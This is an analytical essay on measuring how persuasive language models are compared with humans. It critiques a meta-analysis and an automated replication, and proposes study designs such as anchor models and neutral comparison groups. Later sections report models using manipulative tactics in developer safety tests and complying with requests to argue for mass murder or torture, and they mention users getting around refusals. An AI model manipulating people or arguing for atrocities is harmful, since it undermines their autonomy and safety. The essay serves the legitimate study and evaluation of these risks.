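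$$\hat{\mu} \pm t_{k-2}\sqrt{\tau^2 + SE^2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of effects and $t_{k-2}$ is a multiplier from the *t* distribution. With 12 effects the multiplier is 2.23 instead of the usual 1.96, because so few results give only a rough estimate of τ. As studies accumulate, the standard error shrinks towards zero, but the prediction interval still extends at least about 1.96τ on either side of the average.

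### An average close to zero

For a meta-analysis published in December 2025, Hölbling and colleagues searched five databases for papers released after December 2022 whose titles combined a word such as "persuasive" with one such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". The search ended on 22 May 2025 and found 112 distinct records. The team rejected 63 based on their titles and abstracts and 38 more because of their design, often because they lacked a valid comparison between a model and a human. Another four didn't report the numbers needed to calculate an effect size. The remaining seven studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 effect sizes.

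The average was *g* = 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On an attitude scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, the model's average lead would be 0.5 pp, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.3 pp. This interval is narrow enough to rule out a large average advantage for either side across the kinds of experiment that researchers had run by then.

The I² of 75.97 per cent means that sampling error does not explain most of the variation between results. The paper gives no prediction interval, but a rough one can be calculated from its figures. If all 12 effects had equal weight, the standard error of 0.036 would imply a total variance of 12 × 0.036², or 0.0155, for each effect. Multiplying this by 0.7597 gives a τ² of 0.0118, so τ is about 0.11. The prediction interval is then 0.023 ± 2.23 × √(0.0118 + 0.0013), or −0.23 to 0.28. On the same 25-point scale, the true result of a new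 comparison could be anywhere from a human lead of 6 pp to a model lead of 7 pp.

So the finding of "no difference" applies only to the average, and it does little to predict whether a particular model will be more persuasive than a particular group of people.

### What went into the average

The 12 effects come from very different experiments. The table's last column is the sum of the coefficients that Hölbling and colleagues published for their joint model, which predicts each result from the language model family, the format and the subject.

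| Experiment | Model | Format | Outcome | Effects | Participants | Joint model's estimate, *g* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chat | Compliance rate | 1 | 708 | −0.07 |
| Political chats | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Chat | Attitude | 2 | 8,411 | −0.02 |
| Debates (Salvi and colleagues) | GPT-4 | Chat | Attitude | 2 | 600 | 0.22 |
| Health stories | GPT-4 | One message | Policy support; intention | 2 | 734 | −0.05 |
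| Propaganda | GPT-3 | One message | Agreement | 1 | 4,116 | −0.10 |
| Vaccination messages | GPT-3 | One message | Rating of the message | 2 | 1,245 | 0.17 |
| Policy messages | GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | One message | Policy support | 2 | 1,608 | −0.05 |

About 40 per cent of participants were in experiments with GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and only 8 per cent were in experiments with GPT-4. The coding scheme records recruitment site, message length and type of scale, but not who the human persuaders were or how long after the message the researchers measured opinions. Readers therefore can't tell from the data table whether a model tied with a crowd worker or a professional.

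Five of the seven studies contribute two effects each, and the analysis treats all 12 as independent. Results from the same laboratory, with the same materials and scale, are probably more alike than results from different laboratories. If each pair were effectively a single result, the reported standard error of the average would be up to about 30 per cent too small.

The preprint counts seven one-message effects and five chat effects in one place, but eight and four in another. Hölbling and colleagues give seven and five throughout the journal version, which agrees with the table. The estimates are the same in both versions, so the error was probably in the text and not in the analysis.

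### Why GPT-3 seems to beat GPT-4

Such varied results invite the question of what separates the experiments in which models did well from those in which they did badly. Hölbling and colleagues first tested one feature at a time. None made a significant difference:

- GPT-3.x scored 0.06 below GPT-4.x (interval −0.25 to 0.12).
- Claude 3.x scored 0.10 below GPT-4.x (−0.30 to 0.10).
- Single messages scored 0.05 below chats (−0.20 to 0.10).
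- Political subjects scored 0.04 below health (−0.20 to 0.12).

A combined regression on model family, format and subject explained 81.93 per cent of the variance between studies, and several of these features became significant. The order of the GPT models also reversed, with GPT-3.x now 0.219 more persuasive than GPT-4.x, relative to humans (interval 0.017 to 0.420).

This reversal comes from just two experiments, so it is not evidence that older models persuade better. Each combination of model family, format and subject in the table occurs in only one study, and health is the only subject on which both GPT-3.x and GPT-4.x wrote messages in the same format. The coefficient therefore equals the average result of the vaccination study minus that of the health-story study, or 0.17 − (−0.05) = 0.22. The two experiments used different topics, human-written texts and recruitment sites. The vaccination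 readers also rated the messages, while the story readers reported their policy support and intentions. Any of these differences could produce a gap of 0.22.

The coefficient for single messages, −0.494, combines effects from four studies. It equals the effect for health stories minus that for debates, plus the effect for policy messages minus that for vaccination messages. On a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, it would mean that switching from chat to a single message reduces a model's lead over humans by 12 pp. GPT-4o's entire immediate effect in chat was about 9 pp in the 2025 project, so a reduction that large is hard to believe.

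The joint model also puts the quiz experiment at −0.07, slightly in the humans' favour, although the paper on that experiment is now titled *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

The joint model's explained variance of 82 per cent is less impressive than it sounds, because the model fits six numbers, five predictor coefficients and an intercept, to seven studies. In an ordinary regression on seven study averages, five predictors unrelated to persuasion would on average explain 5/6, or 83 per cent, of the variation. The published figure measures something slightly different, the fall in the estimated τ², which makes some allowance for the number of predictors. But that allowance assumes 12 independent results, and the results come from only seven studies.

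Hölbling and colleagues acknowledge that "with few studies and many predictors, the combined model may overfit the data". Their abstract and discussion nevertheless present the combined model as a sign that format, subject and language model matter. These factors may well matter, but the seven studies can't show how much or in which direction.

An earlier version of the meta-analysis *The Persuasive Power of LLMs* pooled 12 effects from eight studies with 20,184 participants and found an average effect of *g* = 0.01. The revised version has 2,762 fewer participants and almost the same average, but the share of variation that the joint model left unexplained rose from 14.30 to 35.51 per cent.

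### Studies that may be missing

A meta-analysis can pool only the results that researchers make available. Publication bias arises when striking results reach readers more often than dull ones. It affects small studies most, because they need a large effect to reach statistical significance. With 300 participants, *g* must be about 0.23 to be significant, compared with about 0.06 with 4,500. If researchers don't release their insignificant results, the small studies that remain will tend to report large effects.

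Egger's test checks for this pattern by testing whether small studies report systematically different effects from large ones, and it was significant here (*p* = .018). A second method, trim-and-fill, plots each effect against its precision and fills any gaps on one side of the plot with mirror images of the outlying studies. It added no studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. They attribute the significant Egger's test to how few and how varied the studies are, and they point to one small study with a large effect, probably because its model had personal information about the participants.

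Twelve effects are barely enough for either test, so "low risk" is a generous reading. The four GPT-4 effects also come from the four smallest experiments, with 300 to 386 participants each, so a difference between small and large studies cannot be separated from a difference between GPT-4 and the other models.

The team also recalculated the average without the preprints to check whether it depended on unpublished work. The remaining nine effects averaged 0.046 (−0.052 to 0.145), still indistinguishable from zero. But the preprints included every Claude experiment, so leaving them out also removed the newest models.

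A more concrete gap is that the team excluded four of the 11 papers that passed the design criteria because they lacked the necessary statistics. The team wrote to their authors but did not get enough information to include the papers. Their results could have moved the average either way.

### The same question with a different answer

In July 2026, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, a group that included two of the three original researchers, automated a meta-analysis of almost the same question. In their system, described in *AutoSynthesis* (2026), language models search for papers, select them and extract the numbers, and ordinary statistical code pools the results. A run took about half an hour and cost about $1.50. The system found 28 records and pooled 20 effects from eight studies.

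| | Hölbling and colleagues | Taherinezhad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Effects and studies | 12 from 7 | 20 from 8 |
| Average *g* (95% interval) | 0.02 (−0.048 to 0.093) | 0.143 (0.059 to 0.226) |
| I² | 76% | 88% |
| Approximate prediction interval | −0.23 to 0.28 | −0.24 to 0.53 |
| Politics minus health, considered alone | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| Egger's test | *p* = .018 | *p* = .006 |

The automated average favours the models and is clearly significant. Taherinezhad and colleagues still describe the two results as broadly similar, because the gap of 0.12 is smaller than a tolerance of 0.20 that researchers have used when reanalysing published studies. That tolerance is too loose for this question because, on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 points, 0.20 is 5 percentage points, which is more than the AI's pooled lead over elite debaters in 2026. Readers would also draw different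 conclusions from "no difference" and "more persuasive than the controls".

Part of the gap arises because the system compared model-written messages with "non-LLM or human-authored control messages", which need not be attempts by humans to persuade. Another part comes from the choice of studies. The system recovered five of the original seven and added three others, one of which measured which messages people preferred, not whether the messages persuaded them. The original meta-analysis's lead author judged that study irrelevant, but it remains in the average.

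The extracted values also differed, with a correlation of only 0.69 across seven effects that appear in both analyses. Much of the disagreement therefore arises before pooling, when someone has to decide which of a paper's results to use.

The newer, automated analysis also reverses the order of topics. In Hölbling's joint model, language models did 0.22 worse against humans on politics than on health, while in the automated analysis they did 0.20 better. Claude came last in the joint model, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average in the automated analysis (0.393, from two effects). The automated result isn't better evidence, since 19 of its 20 effects come from the United States and several of its subgroups have only two or three effects. But if the order of topics and models depends on which eight or so studies are included, neither order deserves much trust.

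Results vary widely in both analyses. Zero lies well inside both prediction intervals, so even in the analysis that favours the models, humans could be more persuasive in the next comparison.

### A tie in the pool and a win in 2026

The average of 0.02 appears to contradict Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), who found that AI was more persuasive than every class of human persuader they tested. It also appears to contradict Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, who wrote in a 2024 survey that AI systems had already matched or surpassed human persuasiveness in several fields. The survey's claim is easy to reconcile with the average, because a system can surpass humans in some experiments while the average over all experiments is close to zero.

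The dates of the studies partly explain the 2026 result. Hölbling's newest model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the 2026 project tested models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the pooled data are much older. According to Stanford Sociology's *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, the policy-message experiments took place in late 2022 and compared GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with lay writers. Hölbling and colleagues also added the studies to the average one at a time in date order. The early results slightly favoured humans, and the average rose to zero as later studies were added. They caution that this rise may reflect the move to chats and personal information rather than better models.

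The format probably matters as much. Seven of the 12 effects come from single messages of fewer than 500 words, where a human writer doesn't have to type quickly and the model can't add material over several turns. The AI's lead in 2026 seems to have depended on that extra material, because it vanished when the AI wrote replies of human length at human speed. If volume is the AI's main advantage, one would expect it to match humans in single messages and beat them in live chat.

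But format can't be the whole explanation. The largest input, with 8,411 participants, involved chats with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the joint model estimates its effect at almost exactly zero. The 2026 models also had instructions to provide facts, and the human comparison in the earlier experiment may have been tougher. The meta-analysis didn't code either difference.

The 2026 project recruited champion debaters and professional canvassers, whereas the policy-message study used lay writers. Stronger opponents should, if anything, have made the AI's lead smaller, but the AI did better in 2026. The changes in models, format and instructions must therefore account for more than the whole improvement, at least compared with the studies that used ordinary people.

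The results also conflict less than the headlines suggest. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 25 points, the AI's 2026 leads of 4.6 to 8.2 pp correspond to a *g* of 0.18 to 0.33. The older studies' prediction interval for a new experiment extends to 0.28, so it includes every lead except the one over random laypeople.

Adding the 2026 project to the pool would hardly change the average. With τ at 0.11, a single result could carry no more than about 10 per cent of the total weight, even one based on more than 16,000 conversations about attitudes. If the project entered as one result with a lead of 6 pp, or 0.24 in *g*, the average would rise from 0.02 to about 0.04, and the confidence interval would still include zero. A reader could then cite an up-to-date meta-analysis for the claim that AI and humans are equally persuasive, even though AI had beaten champion debaters in an experiment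 a few months earlier.

### Whether to pool at all

Pooling the difference in persuasive effect between AI and humans is easier to defend than pooling effects relative to a control group. Ideally, each study has the model and the human argue the same issues to similar people, who answer the same questions after the same delay. Subtracting the human's effect from the model's then removes much of the variation between studies. Searching for studies by written rules also guards against cherry-picking. Before the meta-analysis, people could cite the debates with GPT-4 alone as evidence that models win easily, or the propaganda study alone as evidence of a tie or a small human advantage.

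The objection is that "human" and "language model" mean different things in different studies. The 3.6 pp gap between elite debaters and random laypeople in 2026 equals 0.14 in *g*, which is larger than the estimated τ for all the studies in the pool. The models also differ, so the pooled estimate of 0.02 averages over systems from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and doesn't describe any single model that someone could deploy.

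Some researchers object to using a common scale. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) repeats an argument from 2022 that persuasiveness scores are not comparable when systems differ in how interactive they are. On this view, a score for a leaflet and a score for a conversation measure different things, even after both are divided by a standard deviation. This is a fair criticism of an average that combines leaflets from one laboratory with chats from another. It doesn't rule out every comparison, because an experiment can randomly assign people to read a text or hold a chat and then ask them the same question.

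The objections apply more strongly to the average than to the estimate of spread. The average depends on which experiments people happened to run before May 2025, but the spread is useful because it shows that one AI–human comparison is a poor guide to the next. The prediction interval is therefore the best single result to quote from this meta-analysis.

Meta-analysis works better when the studies share a design. In their experiment on single messages, Hackenburg and colleagues used a random-effects meta-analysis to combine results for 24 models tested on the same issues with the same survey questions. The remaining variation reflects differences between the models much more than differences between laboratories.

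## Designs that make studies and model generations comparable

The average condition in the 2025 project moved attitudes by 9.4 pp, and the AI in the first two experiments of the 2026 project moved them by 13.9 pp. Six of the later paper's eight authors also worked on the earlier one, but the two numbers may not be comparable. Model size alone probably does not explain the 4.5 pp gap. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) estimated a gain of 1.59 pp for each tenfold increase in compute, so compute would have had to grow almost 700-fold in about a year.

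Much stayed the same, including the recruitment site, the form of the attitude questions and the number of turns allowed. The table lists what changed, with a rough estimate of how much of the gap each change could explain.

| What changed | 2025 project | 2026 project | Possible share of the 4.5 pp gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in the average | Small open models as well as frontier ones | Six frontier models | About 0.6 pp |
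| Prompt | Average over eight strategies | Facts and evidence only | 1.2 to 2.3 pp |
| Issues | 697 stances in most experiments | Ten stances that debaters chose | 1.2 to 2.5 pp by chance, perhaps more |
| Comparison group | No persuasive conversation | Neutral chat | About zero, or slightly negative |
| Length of chat | Average of 7 turns and 9 minutes | Median of 6 turns and 14 minutes | Unclear |
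| Knowledge of the partner | Consent form mentioned an AI model | Researchers did not say whether the partner was human | Probably little |

The 0.6 pp for the models comes from the third experiment in 2025, where the four developer-trained models averaged 10.0 pp. The range for the prompt comes from comparing the facts prompt, which had an effect of 10.60 pp, with the overall average (1.2 pp lower) and the basic prompt (2.3 pp lower). The true figure could be larger, because the facts prompt helped the most persuasive 2025 models more than it helped the older GPT-4o.

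The models and prompt together account for 1.8 to 2.9 pp, leaving 1.6 to 2.7 pp unexplained. The choice of issues could explain a remainder of that size, because an average over ten issues is noisy and the debaters picked stances they expected to win. Averaging over the 2026 project's three attitude experiments lowers the AI's effect to 12.9 pp and the remainder to between 0.6 and 1.7 pp.

The extra minutes are harder to interpret. The median of 14 minutes includes chats with human persuaders, who took about a minute and a half per reply. Conversations with the unrestricted AI in the second experiment lasted 6.5 turns, close to the 7 turns of 2025, but the average number of factual claims per conversation rose from 5.6 to about 37.

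At the 0.30 pp per claim that the 2025 team found across prompts, that rise of 31 claims should have added 9.4 pp, twice the actual gap. The logarithmic relation in the 2026 data would predict about 7 pp, which is still too much. Either the return on extra claims falls quickly, or the two projects counted claims differently. In both cases, the claim count can't be used to convert one project's effects into the other's.

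### GPT-4o as a link between the projects

The two projects can be compared more directly through GPT-4o, which both tested. If GPT-4o was more persuasive in 2026 than in 2025 under the same prompt, the improvement must come from changes in the issues, comparison group and procedure. Subtracting that improvement from the 2026 estimate for a newer model, such as GPT-5.4, would make the estimate comparable with the 2025 results.

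The link fails unless the version is the same, and the two versions of GPT-4o in the 2025 project differed by about 3 pp. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) call their model ChatGPT-4o in the main text, without a date. They plot its effect alongside the other models' and tabulate it in the supplement. Whatever that estimate is, its meaning depends on the version:

| Version in the 2026 project | Effect in 2025, all prompts | Effect expected with the facts prompt |
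|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8.62 pp | 9.8 to 10.9 pp |
| March 2025 | 11.76 pp | 13.0 to 14.1 pp |

If the 2026 estimate were 13 pp, the March version would imply that the new conditions made no difference and that the two projects were directly comparable, while the August version would imply that the new conditions had added 2 or 3 pp to every model's effect.

The second row of the table implies that a model available in March 2025 would probably have had an effect of 13 to 14 pp if the researchers had used only the facts prompt. The AI average from the first two experiments of 2026 was 13.9 pp. The published averages therefore show no clear sign of improvement, but this comparison doesn't prove that newer models are no more persuasive, because it compares the best model of one year with the average model of the next.

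Both teams have released data, so anyone can calculate the link, but it won't be very precise. If the 2025 team divided the 19,812 people in the third experiment evenly among four models and eight prompts, at most about 600 of them talked to the March version with the facts prompt. If answers have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for first ratings, the average for 600 people has a margin of error of ±1.6 pp. That margin is as large as the gain from a tenfold increase in compute, and the error in the 2026 estimate adds to it.

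### Testing old and new models side by side

The cleanest way to compare two model generations is to randomly assign participants to the old or new model in a single experiment and keep everything else the same. This comparison doesn't need a control group, because the control group's average would cancel out when one model's effect is subtracted from the other's.

The number of people needed depends on the size of the difference, the spread of answers and the risk of missing a real difference. Researchers usually aim for 80 per cent power, meaning that an experiment has an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant result if the difference is real. The number per group is then

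$$n = \frac{2s^2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

where $\delta$ is the true difference and $s$ is the unexplained standard deviation of the answers. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for significance, and the 0.84 comes from the 80 per cent. For a difference of 1.59 pp and a standard deviation of 20 points, the formula gives 2 × 400 × 7.85 / 2.53, or about 2,480 people per model.

Few studies are that large. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) aimed for about 1,000 conversations in each class of human persuader, the most that their budget, schedule and the Prolific pool allowed. With two groups of 1,000, a study can reliably detect a difference of 2.5 percentage points or more. That was enough to distinguish the AI's effect from the debaters', but it would not be enough to detect the effect of a tenfold increase in compute.

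A government body or a large company could afford this. Paying 4,970 people £12 an hour for a 20-minute session costs about £20,000, before the platform's fees.

Researchers also have to choose how to prompt the two models. Giving both the same prompt is simple, but a prompt that suits the new model may make the old one less persuasive. Giving each its best prompt is closer to what a determined campaign would do, but if the best of eight prompts is chosen from noisy estimates, its estimated effect is usually partly luck. To avoid this problem when looking for the most persuasive combinations, the 2025 study used an algorithm to predict each conversation's effect from other people's data, selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions, and then measured their actual effect. A comparison of generations could likewise choose each model's prompt using half of the participants and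 measure its effect using the other half.

### An anchor model in every wave

Retesting old models becomes expensive as they accumulate. Comparing a new model with ten predecessors takes eleven groups of participants. If researchers test one fixed model, called an anchor model, in every wave of experiments, they need only two groups, one for the new model and one for the anchor.

Suppose wave 1 tested an old model $O$ and the anchor $A$, and wave 2 tests a new model $N$ and the anchor again. The estimated difference between the new and old models is

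$$N - O = (N_2 - A_2) - (O_1 - A_1)$$

where the subscripts show the wave. If wave 2 happens to have easier issues or a more receptive audience, the anchor's effect rises too, and subtracting it removes the advantage. The cost is that four noisy averages go into the estimate instead of two. This doubles the variance, so each group has to be twice as large.

| True difference between models | People per group, same experiment | People per group, two waves and an anchor |
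|---|---|---|
| 1.0 pp | 6,280 | 12,560 |
| 1.59 pp (ten times the compute) | 2,480 | 4,970 |
| 3.14 pp (the two versions of GPT-4o) | 640 | 1,270 |
| 4.5 pp (the gap between the two projects) | 310 | 620 |

For 1.59 pp, the two groups in wave 2 need 9,940 people in total, compared with 4,970 for a direct test against one old model. Retesting the old models therefore takes fewer people with one or two predecessors. With three, both designs need the same number, and with more, the anchor needs fewer, provided that earlier waves were large enough. The anchor is also the only option when a predecessor is no longer available.

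A single anchor gives the right correction only if the new conditions add the same number of points to every model's effect, but they may multiply effects instead. For example, a weak anchor might rise from 6 pp in wave 1 to 7.5 pp in wave 2 while a strong one rises from 10 to 12.5 pp. Both rise by a quarter, so a new model that scores 15 pp in wave 2 corresponds to 12 pp in wave 1. A researcher with only the weak anchor would subtract 1.5 points and report 13.5 pp. Two anchors of different strength would reveal the problem but require another 4,970 people per wave. A small and a large open model, such as the 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, would be natural candidates.

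#### Why closed models make poor anchors

An anchor has to stay the same, but researchers can't guarantee that for a model they access through a company's servers. The company can withdraw the model, or replace it under the same name with one that differs from it as much as the two versions of GPT-4o differ from each other. Once a version is withdrawn, researchers can't test it alongside newer models.

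Open models avoid this, since researchers can store a copy and run it for as long as they like. They also need to save everything else the system uses. In the 2025 experiments, the small Llama's gain from reward modelling depended on a version of GPT-4o that chose among its replies, so a stored copy of the Llama alone would not reproduce the result. The neutral chats in the 2026 project also used ChatGPT-4o. Using a different model for those chats would probably change little, but a careful protocol would use an open one there as well.

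A model's information becomes outdated even if the model is perfectly preserved. A model that stopped learning in 2024 will argue about housing in 2028 with old figures and without mentioning recent events. If this lowers its effect by 1 pp, the calculation will add 1 pp to the estimated progress of every newer model. That is partly right, because up-to-date facts are one advantage of a new model. But the result is then an estimate of newer models' lead over an outdated one, which will grow even if only their information improves.

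A static message would be a much cheaper anchor. Researchers could show the same 200-word texts in every wave and check whether they still persuaded readers as much. This would detect changes in the audience, the issues and the questions, but not changes specific to chat, such as a faster interface or people's growing familiarity with chatbots. The texts would also go out of date.

### Simulated persuadees

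Recruiting thousands of people for every new model is slow, so researchers have tried using language models as simulated persuadees, but the results can depend on the simulator. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, compared an ordinary language model with a simulated persuadee that tracks several linked beliefs and updates them after each message. In response to a naive persuader, included as a deliberately weak test, the ordinary model moved 7.6 points towards the persuader's position on a 100-point scale, while the belief-tracking persuadee moved 6.9 points away. The choice of simulator also changed the ranking of frontier models as persuaders.

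Moore and colleagues present their simulator as far more realistic than a plain language model. A judge scored its conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people and about 65 for the plain model. But the judge was another language model, GPT-5.4, and a simulated persuadee can sound human without ending with the attitude a person would have. Simulated persuadees could help researchers discard weak prompts before recruiting people, but they can't yet replace people in comparisons of model generations, where the true differences may be a point or two.

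The same team's open platform would help more, because it asks persuadees to rate their agreement again after every message from the model. Researchers can then compare models at the same point in the conversation, even if some chats run longer. In the team's data, about half of the persuadees hardly changed their ratings, and the rest changed them early and then partly reverted. Asking after every message might affect the answers, for example by making people want to look consistent. A study that uses this method should randomly assign some persuadees to answer only at the start and end.

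### Issues, comparison group and data

If every wave uses the same 50 issue stances, a difference between waves can't come from the choice of issues. But an issue can change while its wording stays the same, for instance when a government adopts the policy, and a developer could train a model on a published list. Drawing issues at random from a large list for each wave avoids training on the test but adds noise. One compromise is to keep half of the issues and draw new ones for the other half in each wave. If a new model's lead over the anchor is much larger on the old issues than on the new ones, the old issues are no longer a reliable test.

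Studies need shared topics, a shared scale and enough participants to be comparable. British studies can take their topics from the 697 stances from 2025. Moore and colleagues rightly reused debate topics that Salvi and his co-authors had published, but their scale ran from 0 to 100 and Salvi's had five points. Their main text condition also had only 32 completed conversations. With two groups of that size and a standard deviation of 20 points, the smallest difference they could reliably detect would be 14 points.

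A shared neutral group is efficient when an experiment tests many models, because every model can be compared with it. It should be about the size of one model's group multiplied by the square root of the number of models, or roughly 2.4 times as large for six models. Chance errors in the neutral group affect every model's estimated effect equally. The first two 2026 experiments had 1,547 neutral conversations, so their average has a margin of error of about 1 pp if the conversations are treated as independent. If that average happened to be 1 pp too low, every persuader in those experiments would look 1 pp too strong, but their ranking would not change.

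A neutral group would also help make existing studies comparable. The effect of the information cards in the study by Akbulut and colleagues, compared with small talk, is unknown. An experiment that randomly assigned 1,000 people to the policy cards and 1,000 to small talk would measure that effect to within about 1.75 percentage points. Everyone who had used the cards could then express their results relative to small talk. Doing the same for finance and health would bring the total to 6,000 people.

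The last requirement is a 0–100 rating before and after the conversation, with every participant's answers released. From those answers, other researchers can calculate an average shift, a standardized effect, an odds ratio or a result for opponents only, so nobody has to agree on the best summary in advance. A useful file would contain, for each participant:

- each rating, with its date, including follow-ups
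- the issue and the side argued
- the condition, the exact model version and the prompt
- whether the person dropped out, and when

The file doesn't need transcripts. They often contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with attitude changes to train a more persuasive model. The UK AI Security Institute, which supported both of Hackenburg's projects, doesn't allow its researchers to share transcripts with third parties. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) therefore published only 24 example conversations, along with the data behind their results and measures calculated from the other conversations, such as the number of claims. Others can check the effect sizes but can't count the claims in a new way.

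### What developers and governments test

The study by Akbulut and colleagues comes closest to a protocol that other laboratories could adopt. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that Google DeepMind was releasing all the materials needed to repeat the study with human participants. The software for running the chats is also public. King calls it the first empirically validated toolkit for measuring this kind of manipulation "in the real world", but warns that behaviour in the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

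Google DeepMind had already used the method to compare two model generations. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test of Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on paid participants in the UK. The company wanted to know whether the new model had reached what it calls a critical capability level, here the ability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". Both models did better than the cards on most measures, with no statistically significant difference between the two models. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level.

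Using one protocol for both models was the right design, but the test was small. It had 610 participants, of whom 421 were in the condition where a model was told to persuade and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use. Even if 421 people had talked to each model, the test would have needed a difference of nearly 10 pp between the models to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, for an outcome that about half of participants showed. For changes of mind, which only people who started on the other side could show, the difference would have needed to be closer to 14 pp. In the larger study that followed, Gemini 3 Pro's advantage over the policy cards was 8 to 14 pp on the two belief measures, so a new model would have needed almost double its predecessor's advantage for the test to be likely to detect an improvement.

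The test could still rule out a large jump, which was the question the company needed to answer before release. But its finding of "no significant uplift" doesn't rule out smaller gains, which could add up over several releases if each test compared a model only with the one before. Using an early-generation model as an anchor would reveal this gradual growth. The report says the results were far below the alert threshold, but its section on manipulation gives no number for that threshold.

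Google DeepMind reassesses a later version of a model if capability tests show meaningful new abilities or a material increase in performance. These tests cover areas such as coding, reasoning and general behaviour. This approach could miss a change like GPT-4o's, because an update that made a model 3 pp more persuasive without improving its coding might not trigger another study with people.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in April 2026, still lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities open to misuse. Public reporting has been less consistent. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, thezvi complained that the company had run its safety tests but published only a quick summary. Outsiders can't compare model generations without seeing the effect sizes, even if the studies share a protocol.

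Akbulut and colleagues cite documents from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI that refer to manipulation or related concepts, including Anthropic's *Measuring the persuasiveness of language models* (2024). Mentioning these concepts in a model card or a statement of intended behaviour is a much weaker commitment than running an experiment with a stated comparison group, and only the experiment produces a number that others can compare.

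European rules give developers a reason to do more to measure harmful manipulation. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's AI Act and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice define harmful manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. The Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where they cause significant harm or are likely to. Experimenters can't ethically cause such harm, so they measure small substitutes such as a donated bonus. A template for developers' safety frameworks from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists harmful manipulation as one of four primary risk categories, with cyber offence, loss of control and weapons such as biological ones. An earlier version (METR, 2025) links to the safety chapter of the Code. Each developer would still choose its own comparison group, scale and delay before measurement, so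 two companies could report results on the same risk that can't be compared.

#### Willingness and ability

A model can also score low because it refuses to argue. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports how often models tried to persuade on topics such as mass murder and torture. Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request, while Gemini 2.5 Pro tried 35 per cent of the time and GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 less than 10 per cent of the time.

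This kind of test is easy to repeat across generations because it needs no human participants, but it measures whether a model will try to persuade, not whether it succeeds. For example, Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but found no evidence that it changed more minds. In an experiment with people, a refusal probably doesn't change the participant's attitude, so a model that refuses one request in five will seem about 20 per cent less persuasive than if it always complied. Few models are likely to refuse to argue for more housing, but researchers should still report the refusal rate next to the effect, because a user who found a way around the refusals would get the full effect.

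### Precedents in social science

Social scientists have dealt with similar problems by running megastudies, which test many interventions in a single experiment with the same population, the same outcome and usually one shared comparison group. The 2025 project is close to this in form. But a megastudy can't keep up with new models, because some of the models it tests have successors by the time data collection ends.

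Repeating a small experiment many times makes model generations easier to compare. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who ran 59 randomized experiments on political advertising in real time and found small effects regardless of context, message, sender or receiver. A similar study of language models would be an ongoing experiment that adds each important model as it appears and keeps the same anchor condition throughout. If audiences became harder to persuade, the anchor's effect relative to a neutral chat would fall.

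In a multi-team study, several laboratories run an identical protocol at the same time. This would show how much results vary between laboratories when the design is the same, which no existing study can do. The AI–human comparisons that Hölbling and colleagues pooled had a τ of about 0.11, or nearly 3 pp on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. If ten teams ran one protocol and their results still varied by 2 pp more than chance allows, standardizing the design would be less useful than it seems. If the variation vanished, the differences in the literature would come from choices that researchers can agree on. The teams would have to give up choosing their own questions, and many would rather study something new.

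### One protocol or many contexts

Akbulut and colleagues are sceptical of a single standard test. Because Gemini 3 Pro's results varied by domain and country, they conclude that developers should test a model in the high-risk settings where people will use it, and they prefer a detailed profile of its effects to "uninterpretable singular numerical scores". On this view, a benchmark built on British policy stances could rank two models correctly without showing whether either would persuade someone to make a bad investment.

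A standard test also can't show how many people would hold a long conversation with a chatbot outside a paid survey. Both of Hackenburg's papers cite *A framework to assess the persuasion risks large language model chatbots pose to democratic societies*, by Chen, Kalla and colleagues, on this problem. King says that Google DeepMind plans to study audio, video and images, as well as models that can act for the user. A protocol limited to typed text would miss all of these.

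The case for a standard is still strong for one purpose, measuring change over time. A developer who designs a new realistic scenario for every release can't tell whether a larger effect comes from the model or the scenario. Using different cards or invented funds in the finance task, for example, could change the odds ratio as much as a new model would. A realistic study is more useful for judging harm, but only if someone can repeat it unchanged on the next model.

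One experiment can serve both aims. Researchers could keep the local issues, realistic stakes and outcomes that matter in each setting, and add a neutral group and an anchor model to each. Adding two groups of 1,000 people to each of the nine studies by Akbulut and colleagues would take 18,000 more participants, nearly twice the original 10,101. Adding them only to the policy study in each country would take 6,000. The finance and health studies would then have no link to other studies, but the policy results could be compared with the largest body of existing evidence, which is about political attitudes.
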